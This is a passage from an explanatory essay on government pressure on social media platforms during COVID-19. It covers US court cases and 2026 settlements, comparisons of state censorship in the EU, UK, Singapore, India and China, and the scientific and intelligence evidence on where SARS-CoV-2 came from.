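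Slavitt could not fine Facebook or open an investigation, but the commission in *Bantam Books* also lacked formal power and still lost. Alito argued that senior White House officials presumably speak for the president, who can seriously damage a platform. A president can direct antitrust enforcement and campaign to change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Facebook also needed the White House to negotiate an agreement with the European Union so that the company could keep moving data across the Atlantic.

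It is harder to tell how Facebook took the email. The company replied that it had "work to do to gain your trust" and soon promised new limits on vaccine posts. Alito read replies like this as signs of submission. But a company might write the same to any important critic, and the clearest internal sign of worry, Clegg's remark about "bigger fish", dates from July.

Slavitt mentioned consequences without naming any. His "options" might have included an antitrust case, which would make his remark a threat, or a speech attacking Facebook, which would have been legal. The Biden administration told the Supreme Court that references to consequences were "fleeting and general". Alito replied that death threats can work "even if they are not delivered every day".

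The Staten Island billboard letter, which also named no penalty, is the closest match among the older cases. A jury could probably find a threat in Slavitt's email as well, though it could also reasonably decide that he was just exasperated. Later public statements make a threat easier to find. On 5 May the press secretary asked platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned Biden's support for "a robust anti-trust program". In July the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing Section 230. Still, Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's what she wanted and what she would give in return, and even Alito conceded that the White House had been subtler than she was.

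Officials can avoid applying unlawful pressure fairly easily. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election claims to platforms, it typically added that it would take no action, favorable or unfavorable, whatever the platform decided.

### *Missouri v. Biden*: a broad injunction and a narrower one

In May 2022, Missouri and Louisiana sued federal officials and agencies, not the platforms. Five individuals joined them in August: three doctors who had criticized lockdowns and mandates; Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, who campaigned in Louisiana against mask and vaccine mandates. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party while the case continues.

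Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in western Louisiana, granted a preliminary injunction on 4 July 2023. It barred officials at the White House and several agencies from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Urging and encouraging are forms of persuasion, so the order covered much more than threats.

The Fifth Circuit narrowed the injunction that autumn, telling officials only not to "coerce or significantly encourage" removals. The judges defined significant encouragement as exercising "active, meaningful control" over a private decision. They wrote that platforms had received "promises of legal regime changes, enforcement actions, and other unspoken threats", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reprinted. They found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI, which had dealt with platforms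 about elections, had probably both coerced platforms and significantly encouraged removals. In their view, the CDC had significantly encouraged removals but had not coerced platforms. They reached the same conclusion about CISA in a revised ruling on 3 October, which Justia's *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023) summarizes.

The finding about the CDC may matter more in the long run than the one about the White House. Platforms often asked the CDC whether a claim was false. If the CDC's answer can turn a platform's decision into the government's, then Meta's method of building its list of banned claims was legally doubtful even without threats. The Supreme Court also left this question open, as Barrett declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right standard.

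### *Murthy v. Missouri*: who caused the removals

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. It ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which means they had not shown an injury that the defendants caused and that a court could remedy. This causal link was hard to show because the platforms, rather than the officials, restricted the posts. Barrett required evidence that a particular defendant had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted that plaintiff's posts on that topic. The plaintiffs also had to show that this would probably happen again, since an injunction can only prevent future harm.

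Barrett's main reason for doubt was that the platforms had their own motives. Facebook was deleting posts about false cures as early as January 2020. All three doctors first ran into restrictions that year, before the White House and the CDC began talking to the relevant platforms. Even in 2021, platforms told White House officials several times that a post didn't break their rules. Barrett also found that Doughty had misread some of the evidence. He had described a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the emails he cited were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter and a portal for reporting similar problems.

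Justice Barrett cited Facebook's expansion of its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021 as a step the company took independently, before White House officials contacted it. The example is weaker than it looks, because this appears to be the change that banned the claim that the virus was man-made. Facebook employees later blamed that ban partly on the new administration, but Barrett left out their explanation. Justice Alito quoted one of them on the "tense conversations" with the administration, but used an ellipsis to omit the employee's mention of "public pressure".

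Hines came closest to proving her case. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official had passed on a suggestion that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But the suggestion was not about deleting groups, and Facebook had replied that it already recommended no health groups. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account over an article about myocarditis in vaccinated teenagers. The CDC had warned Facebook a year earlier about "unsubstantiated" links to new side effects, though nothing in the record shows that it named myocarditis. Barrett allowed that one or two of Facebook's actions against Hines might be traceable to officials. That didn't help Hines, because by the time she sued, the officials' messages about COVID-19 "had slowed to a trickle".

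Alito, joined by two other justices, thought the majority was asking for far too much. In a 2019 case about the census, New York had standing to challenge a citizenship question because it would predictably deter some noncitizens from replying, and the state did not have to identify the households. Alito argued that the same reasoning applied to Hines. The White House pressed Facebook to tighten its rules, and those rules governed every decision about her posts, so the pressure must have affected some of those decisions. He added that the threats of 2021 did not come with an end date. He was also unpersuaded by the fact that Facebook sometimes refused, since a company can often give in without always doing so.

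Barrett replied that in the census case there was good evidence that the question itself lowered response rates. She called the evidence about Facebook "murky" because the company had been limiting the reach of Hines's pages since October 2020. She also objected that the dissent relied on connections Hines had never claimed.

Alito's account of how a platform works is more realistic. Facebook applies general rules, so a change in the rules affects huge numbers of people whom no official ever mentioned. Barrett's argument is stronger about these particular plaintiffs, but her standard has the awkward result that the more general the pressure, and so the more people it affects, the harder it is for any one of them to sue.

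The plaintiffs also argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. Barrett called this "startlingly broad", since it would let any user sue over the removal of anyone else's post. A listener can sue only with a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. This part of the ruling could matter a good deal for AI assistants, because their users are mostly listeners.

None of this makes the pressure lawful, and Barrett accepted that the officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". She also noted that the cause of the past restrictions would have been "the whole ball game" if the plaintiffs had sought compensation instead of an injunction.

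### The consent decree of March 2026

The case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs gather more evidence on standing. On his first day in office, President Trump signed an executive order stating that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". The new administration thus shared the plaintiffs' view. Two of the three doctors left the case to work for the defendants, Jayanta Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Martin Kulldorff in a post at the health department. On 23 March 2026 the remaining parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce.

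The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA. They may not threaten a platform with punishment to make it suppress protected speech, and they may not "unilaterally direct or veto" its moderation decisions. The decree does not bind the White House, whose staff sent the harshest messages. An earlier paragraph of the decree states broader limits on "the Government", but the court cannot enforce that paragraph.

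The decree's text sets a term of ten years, although the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) describes it as "permanently enjoining" the agencies. That description probably comes from the heading above the decree's main paragraphs, "Permanent Injunction", which is the lawyers' term for an injunction that concludes a case, as opposed to a preliminary one.

The decree covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects only what the plaintiffs themselves post on those platforms. The plaintiffs are Hines, Hoft, Aaron Kheriaty (the remaining doctor), and the officials and agencies of the two states, and they must give the agencies bound by the decree a list of their accounts. If the CDC threatened YouTube over somebody else's video, it would probably violate the First Amendment under *Vullo*, but it would not breach the decree. The decree also does not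 cover pressure on the maker of an AI assistant.

The agencies may still send platforms information to use as they wish, and they may say publicly or privately that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat. Enforcement is mild. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must tell the agency and give it at least 15 business days to investigate and correct it. After that, the most the court can do is order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void.

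The parties agree in the decree that it is not an admission about any fact or legal claim, except where the text explicitly says otherwise. The court also made no finding about what happened in 2021. The introduction comes closest to a finding when it quotes Trump's executive order and then gives the decree's purpose as "to prevent such censorship from recurring", which assumes that censorship occurred. Senator Eric Schmitt's office, which supported the settlement, went further in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), announcing that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. That is wrong, because the decree only repeats the president's opinion.

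### The Berenson settlement of May 2026

Seven weeks later the government settled with Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter whom Twitter had banned in August 2021 over his posts about vaccines. His evidence was better than anything in *Murthy*, as even Renée DiResta, a fierce critic of the settlement, accepts. *Settlements-as-Spin* (DiResta, 2026) describes Twitter records in which White House officials asked in April 2021 why Berenson "hadn't been kicked off". DiResta studies online propaganda and has her own dispute with this movement because Jordan's committee investigated the Stanford group where she used to work.

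The same records show that Twitter resisted. It told the White House that Berenson had broken no rule, and it did not ban him for another four months. The complaint closest in time to the ban came from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US drug regulator who was by then a private citizen and a Pfizer board member. Berenson could show that officials had named him, which nobody in *Murthy* could, but there was still a gap between their request and the ban. No judge had to decide whether that gap defeated his claim. A district court dismissed his claims against the federal officials in September 2025 because they had left office and it could offer no remedy. The case was on appeal when the government agreed to pay him $150,000.

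Whether the government also admitted wrongdoing depends on which part of the agreement one quotes. *US Government Settles With Former NYT Reporter in Censorship Case* (Stieber, 2026) quotes the words "did in fact violate the First Amendment", while DiResta quotes a clause stating that the agreement is not "an admission of liability or fault". The two passages are barely compatible. By DiResta's account, the officials "recognize" that Trump's executive order has "acknowledged and conceded" the suppression of speech like Berenson's, so they were agreeing about what the president had said. Berenson says in The Free Press' *Two Drinks with Alex Berenson* that he would not take the money without an acknowledgment.

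### What a sympathetic defendant's signature is worth

The concessions in these settlements are weak evidence because, unlike most admissions, they did not harm the interests of the people who signed them. Slavitt and Flaherty had left the government, and their successors had political reasons to agree with the plaintiffs. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the pressure campaign was "one of the most egregious acts of corruption by the Biden administration". The Justice Department (2026) presented the Berenson settlement as a way of carrying out Trump's executive order. Nobody in either negotiation had a reason to bring up awkward evidence, such as Twitter's refusal to ban Berenson in April. The settlements therefore add almost nothing to what the emails already show about 2021, though the same words would be important evidence if Biden's own Justice Department had signed them.

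The decree binds the three agencies until 2036, whoever is president. If the plaintiffs claim legal fees, the government has promised not to dispute that they won. The Free Speech Center reports that The Washington Post's editorial board hoped future litigants could "throw back in the government's face" the example the decree sets. Those litigants can quote the decree, but only its parties can enforce it, and other courts do not have to follow a settlement as precedent.

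DiResta argues that because most large news outlets ignored the settlements, partisan sites wrote much of what an AI system will find when somebody asks about them. She does not test this, but it is plausible. If she is right, a government can influence what an assistant says about the previous administration by signing a settlement and letting friendly outlets describe it.

### Why so little jawboning reaches a court

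In principle, *Vullo* gave plaintiffs a strong rule. Lakier reads it as categorical, meaning that officials break it whenever they intentionally use threats or promised benefits to suppress speech, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Some lower courts had required much more. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party".

She doubts that courts can enforce the rule by themselves. A phone call is easier to hide than a regulation, and companies that carry other people's speech lose very little by giving in. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission hinted that radio stations could lose their licenses for playing songs that glorified drugs, and its staff then circulated a list of 22. Stations across the country dropped the songs, and some dropped everything by the artists concerned. By contrast, when President Kennedy pressed steel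 companies to hold down prices in 1962, they had all raised them again within a year, because obeying him was expensive. Like the radio stations, a platform asked to delete a post has little reason to sue, and the user who does have a reason usually can't find out what officials said.

Lakier doesn't think the pandemic campaign was unusually effective. Booksellers in the 1950s almost always obeyed, while Facebook and Twitter often refused, perhaps because they were so much bigger. She is more worried about the present, arguing that the current administration has used threats of financial and regulatory harm against private businesses more aggressively than any before it. The same administration signed both settlements.

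She wants legislatures and the executive branch to make it easier for people to bring these cases. DiResta, who has little else in common with Berenson's supporters, backs efforts by the free-speech group FIRE to pass laws that would make government requests to technology companies public. Publishing those requests would have helped Hines, who had to work out from scattered emails what officials had told Facebook and when. It would help users of AI assistants more, because they may not know that an answer has been changed, while Hines at least knew that Facebook had taken down her group.

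## Comparing countries: from requests to criminal penalties

The White House could complain to Facebook in 2021, but it had no legal power to order the company to remove a post. Some other governments did. Government methods during the pandemic ranged from voluntary reports to prison sentences, and the US emails belong near the mild end.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom: reports and flags

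The European Union's method was the mildest. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation, which carried no penalties. In June 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked them to report monthly on how they were promoting official sources about COVID-19 and dealing with manipulation and misleading advertisements. The Commission published the reports from that September. In them, the companies described their policies and gave totals, often without figures for individual countries, and they chose much of what to count. The Commission did not ask them to remove particular posts under this programme, so it gave authors nothing to appeal against.

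"Voluntary" needs some qualification, though, because in December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which now lets it fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A company that neglected its reports risked antagonizing its future regulator.

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit reported individual posts to platforms. It began in 2019 as a temporary team, first used around elections, and the government reactivated it on 5 March 2020. Susannah Storey, the senior civil servant responsible for the unit, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in a witness statement that up to 50 people across government worked on it at its peak (Storey, 2025). She said they searched public posts and checked unfamiliar claims against sources such as National Health Service guidance, the BBC and the fact-checking charity Full Fact. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, they reported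 it as a "trusted flagger", a status that platforms give to organisations whose reports they take seriously. The platform then decided what to do.

The unit only asked platforms to enforce their own rules, but many of those rules followed official guidance. A government could therefore issue guidance, wait for a platform to turn it into a rule, and then report people for breaking that rule.

Storey says that staff were not allowed to refer posts by journalists or members of parliament, and that criticism of the government was outside the unit's remit. She cites the unit's compliance policy as evidence of the ban, but staff only began writing that policy in autumn 2021 and finished it in March 2023. She says it recorded existing practice, which may be right, but a document from 2023 can't show what staff did in April 2020.

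Platforms faced no penalty for ignoring a flag, although the unit belonged to the department that was preparing a law to regulate them. Hardly anyone outside could check the flags. No specific regulator oversaw the unit, and Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall’s Ministry of Truth* (2023) reports that the government refused to let Parliament's intelligence committee oversee it. Users could appeal to the platform, but they probably would not have known that a civil servant had reported their post.

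Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, found that the unit's reports recorded much ordinary political criticism. One "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" included a tweet in which the group's advocacy manager shared a petition on Parliament's website, according to the group's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit*. The tweet's inclusion shows that the unit monitored critics, but not that it asked a platform to remove their posts. The best-known removal requests came from a separate team, the Rapid Response Unit, which made six in April 2020. According to The Daily Telegraph's *On watch Teams tackling disinformation*, all six posts disappeared, and the details of only one are public, a Facebook post apparently by a driver delivering COVID-19 tests to hospitals.

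The Inquiry's April 2026 report concluded that there was "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" about monitoring vaccine-related material online, as quoted in GB News' *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*. This conclusion concerns the practice of monitoring and does not settle whether particular flags were justified. The report did not include the campaigners' evidence that critics had been monitored, and they complained about the omission in Big Brother Watch's *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026).

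### Singapore: orders that anyone can read

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, passed in 2019, lets a minister act against a factual statement that the minister considers false and harmful to the public interest. The minister usually issues a correction direction, which leaves the post up but requires whoever published it to add a notice linking to the government's version. The government announces each order and gives its reasons. A recipient can ask the minister to cancel the order and then appeal to the High Court, but must comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order is a crime, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to a year.

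A correction order can therefore lead to a blocking order. In February 2020, a critic of the government who ran the Facebook page *States Times Review* from Australia ignored correction orders, including one about the virus. The government then ordered Facebook to block the page for users in Singapore. Facebook complied but publicly criticised the order.

In May 2021, Singapore and India each objected to having a coronavirus variant named after it. Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, had warned of a dangerous new strain from Singapore. Singapore ordered Facebook and Twitter to show users in Singapore a notice that no such variant existed, and pointed out that many of its recent cases came from a variant first found in India. That same week, India's technology ministry wrote to social media companies asking them to remove all content that used or implied the phrase "Indian variant", saying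 that the WHO did not use the name (Onmanorama, *India govt asks social media to remove mention of Indian Covid variant*, 2021). Taken literally, the request covered much accurate news about where the variant had first appeared.

Singapore's notice depended on a minister's judgment about what was false, and appealing took time and money. But it at least let readers see both the claim and the government's answer, so people who disagreed knew what they were disagreeing with.

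### India: secret orders that Twitter disclosed

India had already used much stronger powers that April, when its second wave was overwhelming hospitals. On 22 April 2021 it recorded 314,000 new cases, more than any country had before in a single day. The government ordered Twitter to block 32 tweets that day and 21 the next, according to ThePrint's *Modi govt flags over 50 tweets critical of it citing ‘disinformation’*. It asked for around 100 posts to be removed across all platforms.

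In an explanation published by India TV, the ministry said users were spreading panic with old or unrelated images, "communally sensitive posts" and misinformation about COVID-19 rules. The tweets fit this description poorly. Revanth Reddy, an opposition member of parliament, wrote that the health system was collapsing and attached a picture of a mass cremation. Moloy Ghatak, a minister in the state of West Bengal, accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of playing down the pandemic. Several people asked why the authorities allowed the Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu festival, to go ahead. Deep and Chunduru (2021), two journalists who read the tweets, concluded that the official description appeared to be false.

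Twitter's response supports the same conclusion. The company said it removed posts everywhere if they broke its rules, and withheld them only in India if they broke Indian law but not its rules. It had a rule against COVID-19 misinformation but withheld these tweets only in India, so it had evidently not found them to be misinformation by its own standard.

In one of the blocked tweets, Vineet Kumar Singh, an actor in Varanasi, said medicine was hard to get there and criticised political rallies. The information about medicine was useful to anyone in the city with a sick relative. In an emergency, people often criticise officials and give practical warnings in the same sentence.

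The Indian government used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows blocking on grounds such as national security and public order. The official request form, reproduced in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking…) Rules, 2009* (2009), lists these grounds but not false health information. If a company refuses an order, those responsible can be imprisoned for up to seven years, according to WILMap's *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking…) Rules, 2009*.

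In ordinary cases, the rules call for a notice and at least 48 hours to reply before a committee. In an emergency, an official can order the block first and take it to the committee within two days. Cyprus Mail's *India asks Twitter to take down tweets critical of its Covid handling* (2021) reports that the government used the emergency procedure for the tweets. Another rule requires "strict confidentiality" about requests and the action taken on them. The public learned of these orders because Twitter emailed the users and sent the orders to Lumen, a Harvard University project that publishes takedown requests.

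Companies and users have both found it difficult to appeal. Twitter challenged a group of blocking orders from 2021 and 2022, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in June 2023 and made the company pay costs (Dhawan, *Karnataka High Court Ruling on Content Blocking*, 2025). Users often can't obtain the order they want to challenge. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court heard from the founder of a satirical political movement whose X account the government had blocked. The judge cited the confidentiality rule, declined to order disclosure at that stage and sent him to the review committee first. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group that describes the hearing in *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to strike the rule down.

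### China: Li Wenliang's warning

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a WeChat group of former classmates that doctors had diagnosed seven cases of SARS linked to a local market. SARS is the severe respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2003. He added that tests had confirmed a coronavirus whose type was still being identified, according to Human Rights in China's *Wuhan Police's Reprimand Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang*.

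China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) describes the letter of reprimand that the police made Li sign on 3 January, in which he acknowledged that sharing the information was "illegal". The police also announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading false information. Li went back to work, caught the virus and died in early February.

Li had no effective way to appeal. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020) reports that a national disciplinary body investigated after public outrage at his death and called the reprimand inappropriate. On 19 March, eleven weeks after Li signed the letter, the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised. Taiwan News reported that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

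Strictly speaking, Li was wrong to call the disease SARS in his first message. It was a new disease caused by a closely related virus, and his colleagues needed to take much the same precautions. A police officer who checked only whether the patients had SARS could have called the message false and missed its point.

### What YY and WeChat blocked

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured censorship on two Chinese services. YY, a live-streaming platform, kept its list of forbidden words inside its app, which checked each chat message before sending it. The researchers had decoded the list and downloaded its updates every hour since 2015, so they could see every banned word and the date YY added it. On 31 December 2019, the day after Li's messages, YY added 45 terms about the outbreak, according to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020). They included "Unknown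 Wuhan pneumonia", "Wuhan seafood market" and "P4 virus lab" (P4 is the highest biosafety level). YY dropped five of the broadest terms in February.

WeChat, China's main messaging app, was harder to study because it filtered messages on its own servers. The researchers set up a group chat with one Chinese account and two Canadian ones. They sent the text of news articles from a Canadian account and checked whether the Chinese account received it. When a text didn't arrive, they shortened it until they had the smallest combination of words that triggered the block. Similarly, researchers who test AI assistants can only send inputs and infer the rule from the responses.

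Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, the researchers found 516 blocked combinations about COVID-19. Of these, 192 named China's top leaders, mostly President Xi Jinping, and 138 were about government bodies or policies, often in neutral terms. Only 38 contained speculation or unconfirmed claims, the category closest to what Western platforms called misinformation. Another 23 were factual, and 19 mentioned Li. WeChat even blocked a phrase from a foreign ministry briefing in which a spokesperson said China had been notifying the United States about the epidemic since 3 January. The Chinese public did not get a full account until 20 January.

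These figures are better evidence of what kinds of content WeChat blocked than of how much of each kind it blocked. The test used more articles from state media than from other sources, so it probably missed a lot of harsher criticism. The researchers found 132 blocked combinations in January and 384 in the first half of February. WeChat probably tightened its filter, but February also brought far more news about the virus, which gave the test more chances to trigger a block. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) extended the WeChat tests to mid-May and collected 2,174 censored keywords, including some about case numbers and protective equipment.

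No order to YY or WeChat has become public. Chinese law makes companies responsible for what users post, and a company that filters too little can face fines or lose its license. The Citizen Lab infers from the timing that YY came under official pressure in December. This is plausible, but the Wuhan health commission also published its first notice about the outbreak on 31 December, so YY's staff may have read it and guessed what officials would want. Facebook seems to have chosen its "man-made" ban in a similar way, though YY had much more to lose by guessing wrong.

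### Zhang Zhan's two prison sentences

A government that can't easily delete posts from a platform outside its control can still punish the person who wrote them. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, went to Wuhan in February 2020 and published reports on WeChat, Twitter and YouTube. Amnesty International's *China* says her subjects included the detention of other independent reporters and the harassment of victims' families. Police took her from a hotel in May. On 28 December a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and she did not appeal.

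Zhang completed that sentence in May 2024, and police detained her again three months later. In September 2025 a court gave her another four years on the same charge. Lingua Sinica's *Picking Quarrels* explains that the second sentence followed her support for a pro-democracy activist, though news reports often mention it together with her work in Wuhan. The second sentence is therefore evidence of how China treats persistent critics, and only the first is evidence of how it controlled information about the pandemic.

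The charge was public in both cases, but the UN human rights office, OHCHR, said the court had kept independent observers out of the second trial. Zhang decided to appeal this time. According to Prisoners of Conscience Data's *Zhang Zhan*, by November 2025 the detention centre was telling her lawyer that it had already transferred her to serve her sentence, although her family had never received the judgment. She was still in prison in August 2026.

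### Secrecy, force and harm

The cases below run roughly from the least to the most force.

| Case | What stood behind it | Could the public see it? | Could anyone appeal? | Speech affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monthly reports | No penalty, but a law was on its way | Yes | The programme targeted no individual posts | False claims in general |
| UK flags | Platforms' own rules | No | Only to the platform | Suspected false claims |
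| White House emails | Informal pressure | Mostly not at the time | The main lawsuit failed on standing | Vaccine claims, jokes and some true statements |
| Singapore's orders | Criminal penalties | Yes | To the minister, then a court | Statements a minister judged false |
| India's April 2021 orders | Prison for company staff | Only because Twitter disclosed them | Rarely with success | Mostly criticism of the government |
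| YY and WeChat filters | Fines and loss of license | No | No known route | Criticism, neutral news and health facts |
| Li's reprimand | Police | Yes, as a warning to others | No route that worked | An early warning |
| Zhang's first sentence | Prison | The charge was public | Yes, but she did not use it | Reporting and criticism |

Secrecy and legal force vary independently. Singapore threatened prison in orders that anyone could read, while Britain's flags on posts had no legal force and were not public. A reform that only limited what governments may *order* would not affect those flags, and one that only required publication would not reduce the powers of Singapore's ministers. Publication also helps less when the government wants publicity. The Wuhan police announced their action against the eight "rumour-mongers" because they hoped other people would notice.

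The kind of speech suppressed matters at least as much as the method of suppression. Users lost no useful information when Facebook deleted a false cure, but the doctors' warnings in Wuhan could have helped people protect themselves. On 31 December the city's health commission rejected speculation that the disease was spreading between people or infecting medical staff, and the authorities did not confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January. For those three weeks, hospital workers who trusted the commission had less reason to take precautions. Silencing the doctors clearly did harm, though nobody can say how many infections it caused, because officials were also withholding what they knew.

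A moderator can't always tell an early warning from a false rumour when it appears. If a platform had checked with the Wuhan commission that week, as Meta later checked claims with health authorities, it would have got the wrong answer on whether the new pneumonia was spreading between people. The risk of such a mistake is greatest at the start of an outbreak, when health authorities know least and may have something to hide.

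### The requests that are missing

All of these cases became public through a leak, disclosure or inquiry. YY happened to store its word list where researchers could reach it. Twitter chose to send the removal orders it received to Lumen, but its disclosures covered only about half the posts India wanted removed.

A count of known cases would therefore partly measure how open each government and company was. Singapore would have a high count because it announces every order, while a government that made its requests by telephone might have none. A handful of well-documented cases also can't show how often each government acted this way, because researchers and journalists had good reasons to write about the most striking ones.

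## Scientific and intelligence reviews: where the virus came from

In February 2021, Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made. Judging that decision is easier with a sense of how strong the evidence was then and how it has held up since. Nobody knows for certain where the virus came from. Most published evidence points to animals, but nobody has found the animal that infected the first person, and China has not let outsiders check the laboratories where an accident could have happened. Officials have often sounded much more certain, some that the virus came from animals and others that it came from a laboratory.

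### Engineering, escape and release

Read literally, Facebook's ban covered claims that the virus was engineered, but not claims that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory by accident. A natural virus that infected a laboratory worker would still have a natural genome, so evidence against engineering is not evidence against an escape. A few people make a third claim, that somebody released the virus on purpose.

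Deliberate release has the least support. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published their joint conclusions in *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021). The agencies judged that China had not developed the virus as a biological weapon and that its officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. They also reported that China's government was circulating allegations that the United States had created the virus or spread it intentionally.

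The debate over whether the virus was engineered is mostly about the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus infect human cells. None of the virus's known close relatives has one, and scientists had inserted such sites into other coronaviruses before the pandemic. But more distant coronaviruses have natural ones in the same place, and coronaviruses often swap genetic material when two of them infect the same animal. In 2021 most US agencies concluded, with low confidence, that the virus was probably not engineered. Their confidence was low partly because a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had shown in a 2017 dissertation that standard cloning techniques left no trace in SARS-like viruses. Two agencies thought there wasn't enough evidence to say either way.

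"Laboratory escape" also includes infections during fieldwork. If a researcher catches the virus from an animal while collecting samples, the US agencies count that as a laboratory-associated incident, even if the virus had never been inside a laboratory.

### The evidence for an animal origin

The fullest recent review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Much of the evidence it covers concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals as well as seafood. Chinese health officials identified 174 people in the city who fell ill in December 2019. About a third of those with a known exposure history had a link to the market. The early patients tended to live near the market, even those with no known link to it.

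The main objection is that doctors found cases near the market because they were looking there. Under the first case definition, a link to the market could count towards a diagnosis. The definition also required pneumonia, so doctors missed mild cases everywhere. The definition can't directly explain why patients with no link to the market lived near it, but better records from nearby hospitals might.

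The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. Over the next three months, Chinese scientists took 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment and found the virus in 73 of them. China's CDC did not release some of the genetic data until 2023, when other researchers found that several of the stalls with positive samples also had genetic material from raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and palm civets. SAGO considers this the most compelling evidence of a possible jump from animals to people.

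Still, a swab with both raccoon dog DNA and the virus shows only that both had been in the same place. An infected stallholder could have left the virus there. None of the 457 animals that scientists sampled tested positive, but these were mostly strays, vermin and carcasses. They did not include raccoon dogs or civets, which somebody had probably removed by then.

The third line of evidence comes from the virus's family tree. The earliest genomes fall into two slightly different groups, lineages A and B, and both were present at the market. The biologist Jonathan Pekar and colleagues used mutation rates to estimate that lineage B first infected a person around 18 November 2019, give or take a few weeks, and that lineage A made a separate jump into humans soon afterwards. Two jumps so close together are easier to explain if traders were selling infected animals than if a single laboratory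 worker started the outbreak.

Estimates like this depend on a model, though. Most new introductions of a virus die out, so it would take about eight jumps (range 2 to 25) before two were likely to survive. That implies a fair number of infected animals, but no one has caught any. The result also depends on which early genomes scientists have, and the WHO requested more than 500 others that China has not shared. In 2021 ODNI noted that some other analyses of the earliest cases suggested the virus had not started at the market.

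SAGO concluded that the market helped the virus spread, but could not say whether the first infection happened there.

### The evidence for a laboratory accident

Wuhan also has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which probably holds one of the largest collections of bat samples in the world. The closest known relatives of the virus come from bats in Laos and in Yunnan, a province far to the southwest, and the institute's researchers had been bringing samples from Yunnan to Wuhan. If the institute had nothing to do with the pandemic, it is quite a coincidence that the first known outbreak was in the same city.

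But animal traders cover those distances too. The closest known relative of the first SARS virus came from Yunnan, yet the first known outbreak of SARS was in Guangdong, hundreds of kilometres away. Farms in Yunnan were also among those that supplied the Huanan market.

The institute's research makes an accident more plausible. According to ODNI (2023), its scientists had combined parts of different SARS-like coronaviruses, and some of them probably did not always take adequate precautions. In January 2019 they were working on such viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four, despite warnings that this was dangerous.

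The biggest weakness in the case for a laboratory origin is that nobody has shown the institute had the virus. US agencies have found no sign that it held the virus, or a close ancestor, before it received patients' samples in late December 2019. The closest virus it is known to have held, RaTG13, matches about 96% of the pandemic virus's genome, a difference of more than a thousand letters out of roughly 30,000. A direct ancestor would match more than 99%.

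However, the institute did not always publish what it had. In 2015 it collected eight other coronaviruses from the mine where it had found RaTG13, and it did not fully disclose them until 2021. It could have had a ninth virus that remains unknown, but this is only a guess.

Supporters of a laboratory origin often mention that several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019. The US agencies found that their symptoms resembled those of colds or allergies, and that some of the researchers had confirmed illnesses other than COVID-19. The agencies concluded that the illnesses didn't favour either hypothesis.

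Another argument is that nobody has found the intermediate host, the animal that may have passed the virus from bats to people. When the first SARS virus reappeared in late 2003, Chinese authorities swabbed animals at a market in Guangdong, and 14 of 18 tested positive. There has been no similar result for COVID-19 in almost seven years, which would be strong evidence against an animal origin if somebody had looked in the right places. But one survey of 1,941 game animals included only 95 raccoon dogs, and most of the animals came from the wild, not from farms. As of June 2025, China had not given SAGO any results from later testing at the farms that supplied the Wuhan market.

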